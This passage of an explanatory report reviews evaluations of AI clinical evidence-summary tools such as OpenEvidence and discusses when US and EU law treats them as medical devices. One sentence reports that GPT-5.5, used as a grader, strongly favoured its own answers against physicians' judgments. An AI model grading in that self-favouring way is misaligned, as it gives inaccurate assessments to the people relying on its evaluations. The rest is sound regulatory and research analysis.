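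OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians. None of the researchers works for the company, and the statistician analysed the results without knowing which system was which. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians and only 1.2% completed the survey, so the raters may be unusual in ways that nobody measured. About half had OpenEvidence accounts, and those physicians favoured it more strongly, but those without accounts still preferred it by 23 points on accuracy.

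In each study, the questions came from the kind of system that won. Clinicians may send different questions to a chatbot and to a literature tool, and each may be better at its own kind. This can't be the whole explanation, because OpenEvidence also won, by a smaller margin, when Feng and colleagues used questions from HealthBench. It had come last on that benchmark in the first NYU test. The studies used different model versions and samples of HealthBench, but the method of judging probably matters as well. Feng and colleagues had physicians choose between two answers, while the NYU researchers had AI models check one answer at a time against a list.

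The studies also differed in how they accessed OpenEvidence. The NYU team typed questions into its website, whereas Feng and colleagues used a direct software connection and showed every answer in the same format. This may have removed some of the untidiness that lowered OpenEvidence's clarity score at NYU and that clinicians see when they use the website.

The study provides limited evidence about the quality of sources. In the main analysis, physicians rated which answer had more authoritative sources and which was easier to verify, but they saw only the text of the answers, without citations. They favored OpenEvidence on both measures. A separate group of 49 physicians did see the citations and preferred OpenEvidence even more strongly. But the median comparison took 127 seconds, including the time to read two answers and rate them on five dimensions. Few physicians can have opened the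 cited articles to check whether the answers overstated the findings, and they weren't asked to.

Feng and colleagues also had AI models repeat the physicians' comparisons. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and its rankings correlated negatively with the physicians'. This supports the objection that the NYU researchers should not have let the general models grade themselves.

### Severe errors and omissions

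*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) examines what harm could follow if a doctor did exactly what a tool advised. The group, centred at Stanford and Harvard, based 100 cases on real written requests from primary care doctors for specialist advice, and added ten variants of each. In the version revised in July 2026, they tested 20 recent language models and four clinical tools.

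For each case, three physicians rated about 40 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, from 1 (harmful) to 9 (essential). A system makes an error of commission if it recommends an action rated 3 or below, and an error of omission if it leaves out one rated 7 or above. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians considered it severe.

In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a dangerous reaction to the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving the infusion more slowly, after preventive drugs. Wu and colleagues present Gemini's answer as the weaker one.

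The systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The four clinical tools had the lowest rates, and the differences among them were not statistically significant.

These percentages come from an AI grader that matched each answer to the list of actions, and they are not rates of harm to patients. The grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, but it was strict and often counted an omission when an answer implied a step without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might well do without being told. Clinical products also did worse when the researchers typed some of the cases in by hand than when they used a software connection, though the tests took place at different times.

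Two vendors have advertised the study. AMBOSS announced in *Independent benchmark* (2026) that its tool ranked first, with the highest combined score for correctness and completeness and severe errors in only 2.9% of cases. The ranking is accurate, but because the variants are near-copies of the original cases, 2.9% amounts to about three separate cases in 100, and chance could explain the tool's lead on severe errors. OpenEvidence (2026) announced in its headline that physicians had picked its tool more often than all other AI chatbots combined. That claim is about popularity rather than accuracy, and is based on what physicians chose when the study let them use any resource they liked.

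Those physicians took part in a randomised study within the same project, in which each of 101 generalists wrote management plans for six cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with whatever they chose. Their plans scored higher when AI was available, though still below those of many AI systems working alone. The transcripts show that GPT-5.4 often suggested an appropriate step that the physician left out of the plan. If the physicians had included all of its suggestions, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and GPT-5.4's responses in those transcripts.

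Doctors in this study often accepted too little of the tools' advice, which complicates the usual worry that they accept too much. Simply telling clinicians to trust the tools less could therefore deprive patients of useful care. The study does not directly help with scope errors, and Wu and colleagues state that they did not evaluate citations. If a tool recommended a drug to a patient whom the drug's trial had excluded, the benchmark would record an error only if the experts had rated the drug as inappropriate for that patient. It would not show whether the tool had misread the trial, found the wrong trial or ignored the patient's history.

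### Whether citations support the claims

*OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of studies published up to January 2026, found only 11 evaluations. In these, OpenEvidence avoided inventing references and did best on questions that guidelines answer directly. Its accuracy varied more in complex cases, and it often confirmed what clinicians already planned to do. The review also lists "interpretive errors despite accurate citations" among the tool's limitations. That description covers both scope errors and other misreadings, and the review's summary gives no rate for either.

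OpenEvidence's performance may also depend on the user's country. In *Promise or Precaution*, 11 clinicians in six countries gave their locations and searched for ten common conditions. The researchers themselves rated 88% of the results completely or almost entirely accurate. Results for American users matched management guidelines better than results for users elsewhere. A summary that gives American advice to a doctor in Kenya can be faithful to its source and still be wrong for the doctor's setting.

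Other researchers have checked citations sentence by sentence, mostly in general models. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 800 medical questions. Between 50% and 90% of the responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even with web search, GPT-4o left about 30% of its statements unsupported. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (Wang, 2025) found that retrieval from a suitable collection helps. The models Wu and colleagues tested are now old, but newer models still fall short even when given good sources.

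The most recent of these tests is *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, September 2026). The researchers gave 14 models relevant sections from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and asked them 222 invented clinical questions. Each model had to support every claim with an exact quotation. Software checked that the quotation was genuine, and a language model then judged whether it supported every detail of the claim. When the quotation did not, the researchers searched the sections the tested model had read for a better one.

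| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Quotation fully supports the claim | Fully supported after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.6% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

All the percentages are shares of each model's claims. Claude Opus 5 almost always quoted correctly, but most of its quotations covered only part of the claim. The search fixed most of these cases, so the claims were usually sound and the model had quoted too little. This is still a problem for a clinician in a hurry, because the quotation beside the claim doesn't support all of it.

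After the search, 15% of Claude Opus 5's claims (98 claims across 222 answers) still lacked full support, compared with 7% of GPT-5.4's. These figures would include claims that name a wider population than the guideline does, but they don't separate those claims from ones that add a wrong dose or lack a genuine quotation. Singha Roy and colleagues scored overstatement directly, but on general research questions. A clinical test of current products that also scored overstatement directly would fill this gap.

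In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), two physicians and GPT-5.5 judged whether sources supported 300 cited claims, and GPT-5.5 agreed with the physicians on 91%. They differed mainly on claims that go one step beyond the source. In one example, the source warns against a drug when eGFR, a measure of kidney function, is below 30, and the claim is that a patient with an eGFR of 72 needs no change of dose. The physicians accepted 82% of such inferences, and GPT-5.5 accepted 68%. The physicians probably drew on knowledge that was not in the source, which is legitimate in practice but means that two careful checkers can disagree about whether a summary goes beyond its evidence.

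The same study suggests that developers have some control, through training, over how often their systems make unsupported claims. Physicians checked a sample that deliberately included many doubtful claims. They judged 30% of the claims fabricated for a model trained only on whether its final answers were right, compared with 5% for the full version, whose training also took account of faithfulness to the evidence.

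### What a good score can establish

A tool might summarise the invented heart drug trial as showing a benefit in "adults with heart disease" and omit that the trial excluded people with severe kidney disease. A high score on MedQA would show that the tool can pick the right option in an exam question, but it would be no evidence that the tool reports a trial's limits, which the exam doesn't test.

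Physicians' preferences are more useful, since they show that specialists found the answers helpful and noticed few obvious mistakes. But the physicians in these studies would probably have liked the heart drug summary, because it is clear, its figures are correct and its reference is real. A kidney specialist might have noticed the omission, which is a good reason to match raters to questions, as Feng and colleagues did.

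Of these methods, only a citation check compares the claim with its source, and it can still miss this error if the exclusion appears outside the quoted passage. Passing the check therefore shows that the quoted passage supports the claim, but not that the study as a whole does.

All these results also go out of date quickly. Feng and colleagues note that their study is a snapshot and that repeating it for each update would be expensive. A hospital choosing a tool, or a court asking how reliable a tool was on the day of an injury, may have only the results for an earlier version.

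### Patient outcomes

There is much less evidence on whether these tools improve patient outcomes than on the quality of their answers. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT who was not involved in the NYU study, told Spichak in July 2026 that there was "insufficient evidence to claim" that any of these systems would improve patient outcomes. The reviewers of the 11 OpenEvidence studies likewise called for studies in real practice that track patient outcomes. In the NOHARM paper, Wu and colleagues cite a real-world study of AI decision support in primary care and group it with work that relies on experts reviewing cases for errors afterwards. Their own randomised study assessed written plans for cases, and no patient received the care in those plans.

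Adam Rodman, a senior author of the NOHARM paper, doubts that this is the right standard. He told Spichak that nobody expects a reference work to necessarily affect patient outcomes. Hospitals have long bought textbooks without asking for trials. The comparison is weaker for a tool that reads the patient's record and recommends what to do next, because its answer bears more directly on the decision than a textbook chapter does. Without outcome studies, neither developers nor critics can show whether the tools make patients better off overall or how often a misleading summary leads to an injury.

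## When US law treats a summary tool as a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which include software that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. On its face, that definition covers most tools that answer clinicians' questions. A maker may need the FDA's clearance or approval before selling a device. But in December 2016, Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition through the 21st Century Cures Act. One is clinical decision support (CDS), which gives health professionals information or recommendations for decisions about care. CDS is excluded only if it meets four criteria, and the FDA calls software that meets them Non-Device CDS.

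How the criteria apply to AI evidence summaries is not settled. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI but left open which functions count as devices, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

### The four criteria

The criteria come from section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which appears in the US Code as govinfo's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360j*. In simplified form, the maker must intend the software:

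1. not to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from a measuring system;
2. to display, analyse or print medical information about a patient or other medical information, such as peer-reviewed studies and guidelines;
3. to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment;
4. to enable that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

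All four concern what the software is for, not whether its answers are correct. The law also treats each function of a product separately. If a product combines a literature search with a function that analyzes X-rays, the FDA regulates only the X-ray function as a device, although it may consider how the search affects that function.

The FDA explains its reading of the criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance it issued on 29 January to replace a version from 6 January. The guidance does not bind the agency or the public, but it shows developers where the FDA intends to act. It mentions AI only as one of several methods that a developer might have to describe.

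### What the tool may take in

A tool that reads only text usually meets criterion 1. A single laboratory result, such as a potassium level, counts as medical information, and so does a radiologist's written report. But the FDA treats repeated measurements as a pattern. Its examples include hourly oxygen readings, five consecutive intervals between heartbeats, and a day's series of blood tests for heart damage. Software that analyses any of these is a device, and so is software that interprets an ECG trace or a photograph of a skin lesion.

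A freshly written summary can hardly qualify as "other medical information" under criterion 2, although the criterion seems to suit literature tools well because the statute names studies and guidelines. The FDA extends that phrase to material that someone has "similarly independently verified and validated as accurate, reliable, not omitting material information". Nobody checks the summary before the clinician reads it, even though the developer can check the document collection in advance. In the invented heart drug trial, the summary that leaves out the exclusion of people with severe kidney disease omits material information.

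Whether this matters depends on which the standard applies to, the software's input or its output. The guidance suggests that it applies to the input, because the FDA describes criterion 2 as a test of the data that a function uses as input. On that reading, the trial report has to be sound, and the summary of it falls under the other criteria. Applying the standard to the output would make almost every generative tool a device, and FDA staff do not seem to hold that view. At a public meeting for industry in March 2026, transcribed in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), they said that a function built on a large language model "may meet" criterion 4, which would be pointless to say if such functions always failed criterion 2.

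Even under the first reading, it is unclear whether a search snippet counts as medical information. The guidance names peer-reviewed trials as medical information but does not address whether two sentences from a trial's abstract qualify. The research agents that Singha Roy and colleagues tested often cited documents after retrieving only search snippets. If the abstract leaves out the kidney exclusion, the input itself omits material information. FDA staff also said at the same meeting that software fails criterion 2 if nobody can verify that its information comes from well-understood and accepted sources, which is a further problem for chatbots that search the open web.

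### Support and directive

Under criterion 3, the software may inform a professional's judgment but not replace or direct it. It may list treatment options, and even rank them, but it fails the criterion if it gives a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive". It also fails if it makes recommendations to patients or their families, because the statute covers only recommendations to health professionals.

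When there is only one sensible option to recommend, the FDA applies a policy of enforcement discretion, meaning that it does not intend to enforce the device rules even though they apply. In one of its examples, software recommends a specific approved antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. To qualify, the software must still meet the other three criteria. If it also analysed laboratory spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, it would fail criterion 1 and no longer qualify.

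Under the guidance, software that gives a single recommendation still fails criterion 3 and remains a device, but the FDA is using its discretion not to enforce the device requirements. The law firm Cooley goes further than the guidance when it writes, in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, that such software can now be non-device CDS. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that, because the software is still a device, the FDA can withdraw its discretion if it sees a need. A developer that relies on the policy is therefore in a weaker position than one whose software meets all four criteria.

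The policy also fits summary tools poorly. It assumes that a developer can tell in advance whether a function's output will be the only appropriate option, which is feasible for an antibiotic selector but not for a text box that accepts any question. And a scope error can make one option look like the only one. If the summary says that the heart drug benefits "adults with heart disease", prescribing it may seem the obvious choice for a patient with failing kidneys, even though she may well be better off without it.

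### Showing the basis for a recommendation

Criterion 4 matters most for scope errors, because it requires the developer to give clinicians the means to find them. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling disclose:

- the intended use, the intended professional users and the patients for whom the tool is meant;
- the medical information that the tool needs as input, how to obtain it and how good it must be;
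- how the software reaches its recommendations, in plain language;
- the data behind it, in enough detail for a clinician to judge whether they represent her patients;
- the results of studies that tested the software, including any groups in which its performance is unknown or varies widely;
- facts about the individual patient that bear on the recommendation, and anything missing or unexpected in the input.

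Developers may choose another approach if it also allows independent review. The FDA wants them to put the information most relevant to the decision first and avoid overloading the reader. It also expects users to be able to identify and obtain the sources, including the date or version of any guideline.

Two of the FDA's software examples come close to a literature summary. The first ranks approved cancer drugs for a patient by analysing a database of clinical studies. It is not a device, because it identifies the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study, and shows which studies best match the patient's diagnosis and demographics. It also gives the warnings and contraindications from the drugs' labels. The second, which the FDA considers a device, ranks depression treatments in much the same way but does not make the full study reports available, identify the closest matches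 or show the warnings.

By this comparison, a reference number after a sentence is probably not enough. A clinician needs to be able to open the study, and a paywall may prevent that. A tool that ranks treatments for a particular patient should also show how closely the people in the studies resemble that patient. If the heart drug summary had done this, the clinician would have had a good chance of noticing that the trial included nobody with severe kidney disease.

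It is harder to explain how a language model reaches its recommendations than how older software does. A program that applies a guideline can show which rule the patient met. A summary tool can show the passages it retrieved, but it cannot easily show why the model gave one passage more weight than another. FDA staff said in March that they had no specific recommendations on what usability testing could demonstrate adequate review, although the agency may ask for such evidence if it doubts that a product meets criterion 4. Even when a tool lets clinicians check the sources, they may not do so.

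Software for time-critical decisions fails criterion 4 because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. The FDA adds that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The clinician may follow wrong advice, or may fail to act because the software did not prompt her.

### What changed from 2022

The FDA issued its previous guidance in September 2022. Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* describes it as significantly narrower in its exemption than a 2019 draft. That draft distinguished software that "drives" a clinical decision from software that "informs" it. The 2022 version replaced that distinction with four conditions for criterion 3, which Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022) lists. One of them ruled out time-critical uses. The table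 draws mainly on Gonzalez and Newberger's comparison.

| Subject | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Patient information under criterion 2 | The kind that clinicians normally discuss with each other or with patients | Also other information, if accepted sources support its relevance |
| A single recommendation | Fails criterion 3, so the software is a device | Still fails, but the FDA does not intend to enforce if only one option is clinically appropriate |
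| Risk scores for a specific disease | Fail criterion 3 | The FDA gives several examples that it would leave alone |
| Time-critical uses | Fail criterion 3 | Fail criterion 4 |
| Explanation of the software | Detailed disclosure | Much the same list, but a more general account may be enough |

The FDA reissued the guidance on 29 January to delete a reference to time-critical decisions that the 6 January version had left in its discussion of criterion 3. The change makes little practical difference, since software for urgent decisions still counts as a device. The new policy on single recommendations matters more for summary tools. Under the 2022 guidance, developers deliberately added options even when only one was clinically appropriate, according to KevinMD's *FDA loosens AI oversight* (2026). This kept the software from being regulated as a device but made its answers less useful.

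### Three questions to the same tool

Suppose a clinician asks, without mentioning a patient, whether the invented heart drug's class prevents heart attacks. The tool answers that the drugs do so in adults with heart disease, cites the trial and links to the full report, but omits the kidney exclusion. This function is probably not a device. It works from published studies, and the FDA lists "contextually relevant reference information about a disease or condition" among the outputs that meet criterion 3. The link lets the clinician review the basis for the answer. This scope error is just as dangerous as before, but it does not affect the tool's legal status, because a wrong answer does not change what the developer intended the software to do.

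The clinician then pastes in the details of a 70-year-old patient with heart disease, severe kidney disease and slightly high potassium. Anupam Jena, who led the *JAMA* study of OpenEvidence, estimated before the study was published that physicians describe a patient and ask what to do in about 60% of searches, according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026), which cites NBC News.

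The tool's status now depends on the form of its answer. If it finds studies relevant to the patient, it fits one of the FDA's non-device examples, software that matches a patient's information to peer-reviewed literature. If it ranks several treatments, it can still qualify as a non-device, but it should show which studies included similar patients and what the drug labels warn against. Without that information, it looks like the depression software. If it replies "start the drug at 10 mg a day", it fails criterion 3 because it gives a directive. Enforcement discretion would not help, since this patient has more than one reasonable option. The same tool could give all three kinds of answer, depending on how the clinician phrased the question.

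The patient details a tool analyses can also make it fail criterion 1. One potassium result is medical information, but a series of hourly oxygen readings is a pattern. A clinician would seldom paste in such a series, but a tool connected to the hospital's records might retrieve it without being asked. A developer that wants to stay outside device law therefore has to control which parts of the record the model analyses.

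In the third case, a patient who takes the heart drug arrives at an emergency department with dangerously high potassium, and the doctor asks the tool what to give first. Software intended for this purpose is a device. It resembles the FDA's example of software that assesses the likelihood of poisoning by digoxin, another heart drug, and indicates the antidote. The doctor has no time to read a trial report, so the tool fails criterion 4 and does not qualify for enforcement discretion either.

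But most summary tools are for general use, and their developers may never have mentioned emergencies. FDA staff said in March that an acute-care setting alone does not make software a device, and that even software that predicts harm within 24 hours does not necessarily fail criterion 4. An emergency doctor who looks up follow-up care for a patient about to go home is not making a time-critical decision. The National Law Review's *FDA Issues Final Guidance* noted that the 2022 guidance did not define "time-critical decision", and Covington finds that the 2026 version does not resolve the uncertainty.

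In the third case, the doctor's question is urgent, but under the statute, what matters is the developer's intent. A statement that the tool is not for emergencies would help the developer, though it may not settle the matter. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) argues that manufacturers of consumer health chatbots cannot escape regulation merely by making claims about intended use. That argument seems stronger when the developer knows that emergency doctors use the product and designs or promotes it with them in mind.

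### What exemption leaves open

Exemption means that the software falls outside the definition of a device. A developer can reach that conclusion without asking the FDA, though a developer in doubt can request a formal determination or a discussion with the agency. Neither exemption nor enforcement discretion means that a tool has passed a safety test or that the FDA endorses it. When a vendor says that its product "is not a medical device," a hospital learns the product's legal category but not how often its summaries overstate the evidence.

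Congress kept a way to bring excluded software back under device law. Under section 520(o)(3), the Secretary of Health and Human Services can do so after finding that use of a function "would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences". The Secretary must publish the finding with its evidence and a proposed order, allow at least 30 days for public comment, and then issue a final order that identifies the function. The statute requires the Secretary to consider four things:

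- how likely and how severe the harm to patients would be if the software did not perform as intended;
- how far its purpose is to support a professional's judgment;
- whether a professional has a reasonable opportunity to review the basis for the advice;
- who will use it, and where.

For an AI evidence summary with good links to its sources, the second and third factors favour keeping the exemption. The first could outweigh them if the tool often overstated the benefits of dangerous drugs, but the Secretary would need evidence of harm, which is still scarce. Makers of exempt software do not have device makers' reporting duties, so the FDA may also lack the reports that could reveal a problem. The statute separately preserves the FDA's authority over software that meets the criteria for class III, the highest-risk class of devices.

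Summary tools may also be subject to drug labelling requirements, but the FDA states that its guidance does not address these for decision support distributed "by or on behalf of a drug or biological product sponsor", meaning the company responsible for the drug. Suppose the heart drug's manufacturer offered clinicians a summary tool that described the drug as suitable for all adults with heart disease. The tool might meet all four criteria and still raise questions under the rules on how companies describe their drugs. The guidance also does not explain when an independent developer acts on a drug company's behalf. OpenEvidence's advertisers, for example, include drug and device companies. Buying an advertisement beside an answer is different from commissioning the answer, but sponsorship can take forms between the two.

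### The dispute over where the line should be

Many lawyers and developers have argued that the FDA regulates more software than Congress intended. Senator Bill Cassidy complained in April 2024 that the 2022 guidance departed unacceptably from the Cures Act, according to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*. The revised guidance met some of these complaints, but Covington does not regard it as a fundamental shift toward deregulation. The FDA has kept its narrow reading of criterion 3 and has not explained how a developer should decide that only one option is "clinically appropriate". Industry remains wary of what the agency will do next. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks the FDA not to call software a "device" if it falls outside the statutory definition.

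Cooley objects to how the FDA treats urgent decisions, which physicians make throughout their practice. It adds that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single aeronautics paper from 2004, before smartphones were widespread. That paper is thin support for a rule about medicine in 2026, but the rule doesn't depend on it. The statute requires that a clinician be able to review the basis for a recommendation, and reviewing takes time. The FDA's position is easier to defend now that it rests on criterion 4. In 2022, the agency read a time limit into criterion 3, which doesn't mention one.

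Other critics worry about how much software escapes review. Clinicians consulted OpenEvidence during nearly 27 million patient encounters in April 2026, according to Boing Boing. A tool that meets the four criteria can reach that scale without the FDA examining any of its answers. Gonzalez and Newberger, who advise companies on FDA rules, think the agency has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software. But they question whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety, particularly for risk scores and likely diagnoses that nobody has properly validated.

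STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026) raises a different objection, that explainable and traceable AI output is not enough for a safe handover to a clinician. Researchers also need to learn how much information to give, when to give it and how to present it. This seems right for scope errors. A tool could overstate one trial in five and still meet criterion 4 if it linked every claim to the full report and described its methods well, because the criteria give the clinician a chance to catch errors but don't limit how many the tool can make.

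Products built on language models can go through FDA review. In June 2026, UpDoc announced clearance for what it describes as the first software device to use patient-facing language models (McGuireWoods, *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, 2026). Because the device is patient-facing, UpDoc could not have relied on an exclusion limited to software for health professionals. The developer of a summary tool for clinicians can rely on that exclusion if it designs the tool to meet the four criteria.

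## When European and British law treats a summary tool as a medical device

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, prevention or treatment. A tool that recommends treatment for a particular patient normally fits that definition, however well it cites its sources. In the United States, a developer can keep a summary tool outside device law by letting clinicians check the basis for its recommendations, but EU law has no such exemption. Great Britain has its own, older rules but also accepts devices that have passed the EU procedure.

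### What the manufacturer claims

The regulation defines a product's intended purpose as the use that the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions, in promotional or sales materials and in the clinical evaluation (its assessment of the clinical evidence for the device). OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026), a guide for software companies, explains that whether software is a medical device depends almost entirely on what the company claims it does. The same language model could therefore be a medical device when one company sells it but not when another does.

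According to Blatti (2025), in *When Are LLMs for Clinical Documentation Considered Medical Devices*, how doctors use a product does not affect whether it is legally a medical device. Blatti cites the *Brain Products* case (C-219/11), in which the EU's Court of Justice held that use in a medical setting does not make software a device unless its manufacturer intends a specifically medical purpose. This lets manufacturers choose the legal regime that suits them. The danger a product poses does not decide its classification either, so a tool whose mistakes could kill may fall outside device law while a fairly harmless one falls inside it.

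But a disclaimer may not be enough to avoid device law, because advertising also counts in determining a product's purpose. OpenEvidence's terms of use include a disclaimer, but its listing in Apple's app store describes it as "Clinical Decision Support for Healthcare Professionals". If the company marketed the product that way in the EU, a regulator could use the listing as evidence of a medical purpose.

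*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* identifies a weakness in this approach. The law classifies software as informing or driving a decision based on its stated purpose, but the software's actual influence depends on how people use it. For example, a tired doctor may simply follow a summary that the manufacturer describes as background reading.

### Literature search and decision support

The main guidance on software is MDCG 2019-11, the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025). The group represents the EU's member states, but its guidance is not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the regulation means. Sobande's *European Revision of Primary Software Guidance (MDCG 2019-11 Revision 1)* (2025) reports that the European Commission published the current revision on 17 June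 2025, with clarifications but "no substantive changes".

The guidance sets out five questions for manufacturers, two of which matter most for summary tools. One is whether the software does more than store, transmit or compress data or carry out a "simple search", meaning the retrieval of records or information, as in a library catalogue. A summary tool does more, because it writes new text from the passages it finds. A May 2025 working draft of the revision no longer treats a search as simple if it uses natural language processing and contributes to a medical purpose, so even the tool's retrieval step could count as more than a simple search.

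The other question is whether the software acts for the benefit of individual patients. Under both the 2019 version and the draft, software that only provides scientific literature or generic treatment pathways does not. This is the best argument for leaving a literature tool outside device law, but it is uncertain because neither text specifies whether "scientific literature" includes a newly generated machine summary of that literature.

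Classification is much clearer when the tool uses a patient's details. Under the draft, software that combines medical databases with patient data to recommend diagnosis or treatment for individuals is a device. Its examples include software connected to health records that suggests dose changes or flags drug interactions for patients with kidney impairment. This is consistent with the Court's ruling in *Snitem and Philips France* (C-329/16). *Governing medical AI* summarises the ruling, which accepted that software may be a device if it uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, interactions or excessive doses.

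Summaries of the patient's own record are more contentious. Blatti argues that software can be a device if it prepares the information a doctor uses to make a diagnosis, even if it offers no diagnosis itself, and notes that earlier scholars were inclined to disagree. If Blatti is right, a tool that condenses a patient's record before searching the literature could be a device just because it condenses the record.

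A manufacturer may divide a product into device and non-device modules if users can tell which is which. That works for a hospital system with separate billing and dosing programs, but it is difficult for a summary tool with a single text box, where a clinician can move from a general question to a patient's case in the next sentence.

### Rule 11 and the risk classes

Devices fall into four classes, I, IIa, IIb and III, in order of increasing risk. The manufacturer of a class I device can usually declare for itself that the device meets the requirements. Manufacturers of devices in the other classes need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to do this work. A device that meets the requirements carries the CE mark.

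Rule 11 of the regulation puts software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa by default. The software moves to class IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they may cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health. Software that neither informs such decisions nor monitors the body's processes is in class I.

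Read literally, the rule would put a great many summary tools in class III, because a wrong decision about almost any powerful drug may kill. The coordination group takes a milder view. It asks whether a decision based on incorrect information from the software is reasonably likely to have such effects, and offers a table adapted from an international forum of device regulators:

| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives care | Software informs care |
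|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Not serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

The table is only illustrative, and its effect is clearest in the draft's example of software that ranks chemotherapy options for patients with a BRCA gene mutation. Cancer is a critical condition and a bad choice could be fatal, but the software belongs in class IIa because it only informs the doctor's choice. A manufacturer therefore has some room to lower the class by describing its product modestly, but it can't easily reach class I if it accepts that the tool informs treatment decisions.

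### A certified tool: Prof. Valmed

Prof. Valmed, a German product that uses retrieval-augmented generation, shows that a language-model tool can pass this procedure. VDE's *Medical co-pilot* (2025) announced in April that a notified body had certified it in class IIb, and called it the first AI-supported tool for clinical decision support to receive this certification. VDE, a German technology association, advised the company on approval, so it is not a neutral source. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a scholarly article, also describes Prof. Valmed as the first language model with a CE mark in class IIb.

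According to VDE, its staff first planned the route to approval, then helped the company set up a quality management system and write the technical documentation. A partner organisation built and tested the software, which draws on validated specialist sources instead of the open web. The regulation also requires clinical evidence for any claim about a device's medical purpose. It is less clear how much evidence a language model needs, and *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* argues that regulators have given too little guidance on suitable methods.

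iatroX's *Prof. Valmed after the CE mark*, a blog post by a competitor, describes the product's instructions for use. They state that the software gives medical staff recommendations for diagnosing, treating or monitoring disease. They also warn that the answers come from a limited set of guidelines, that advice varies between countries, and that nobody should base a decision on the tool alone. Users must report serious incidents to the manufacturer and the national authority.

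According to iatroX, the product's terms of use also state that it makes no patient-specific recommendations and that its output is not medical advice. The company nevertheless had the tool certified. Another manufacturer might have used the same statement to argue that its product only supplies literature and is not a device. So whether European law covers such a tool depends partly on how its manufacturer chooses to describe it.

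Certification usefully makes the manufacturer answerable to a regulator, but a notified body cannot review every answer the tool will give.

### OpenEvidence leaves Europe

OpenEvidence took the opposite course and ended access to its app in the UK and EU. Telecare Aware's *OpenEvidence app access terminated in the UK and EU* dates the news to 28 April 2026. In a notice on its website, the company blamed "mounting regulatory uncertainty" about how both places treat AI systems, "including, among other rules, the EU Artificial Intelligence Act". According to Telecare Aware, the company also used the notice to invite would-be users to make their voices heard, so the notice was partly lobbying.

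The AI Act is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because its main duties for AI in medical devices were still more than a year away in April 2026 and it has never applied in Great Britain. The Medical Device Regulation was already in force and would probably have covered a product that its maker advertises as clinical decision support. The company would then have needed a certificate from a notified body. Prof. Valmed had obtained one a year earlier, but a tool that answers millions of questions from a much broader literature may well be harder to certify.

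Doctors in Europe can still put the same questions to a general chatbot. *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations* points out that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have no CE mark as medical devices. Blatti explains that software without a specific medical purpose typically doesn't need one. Critics of the regulation therefore have a fair point that the law can keep out a specialist tool while leaving doctors free to use a general one for the same task.

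### What the AI Act adds, and when

The AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs a notified body's assessment. Under Rule 11, nearly every summary tool that qualifies as a device needs this assessment. A tool that is not a device is high-risk only if it has one of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and answering doctors' questions about treatment is not among them. The manufacturer's description of its product therefore largely determines the product's status under both laws.

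Manufacturers of high-risk systems must comply with both the Act and device law, because device law does not expressly cover risks peculiar to AI, according to LexisNexis' *Medical Device AI across the EU and UK* (2025). Two of the Act's requirements are directly relevant to scope errors. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy and known limits, and the design must help the people overseeing it stay alert to automation bias. The Act also requires organisations that use the system, such as hospitals, to assign competent staff to oversee it and to monitor how it works.

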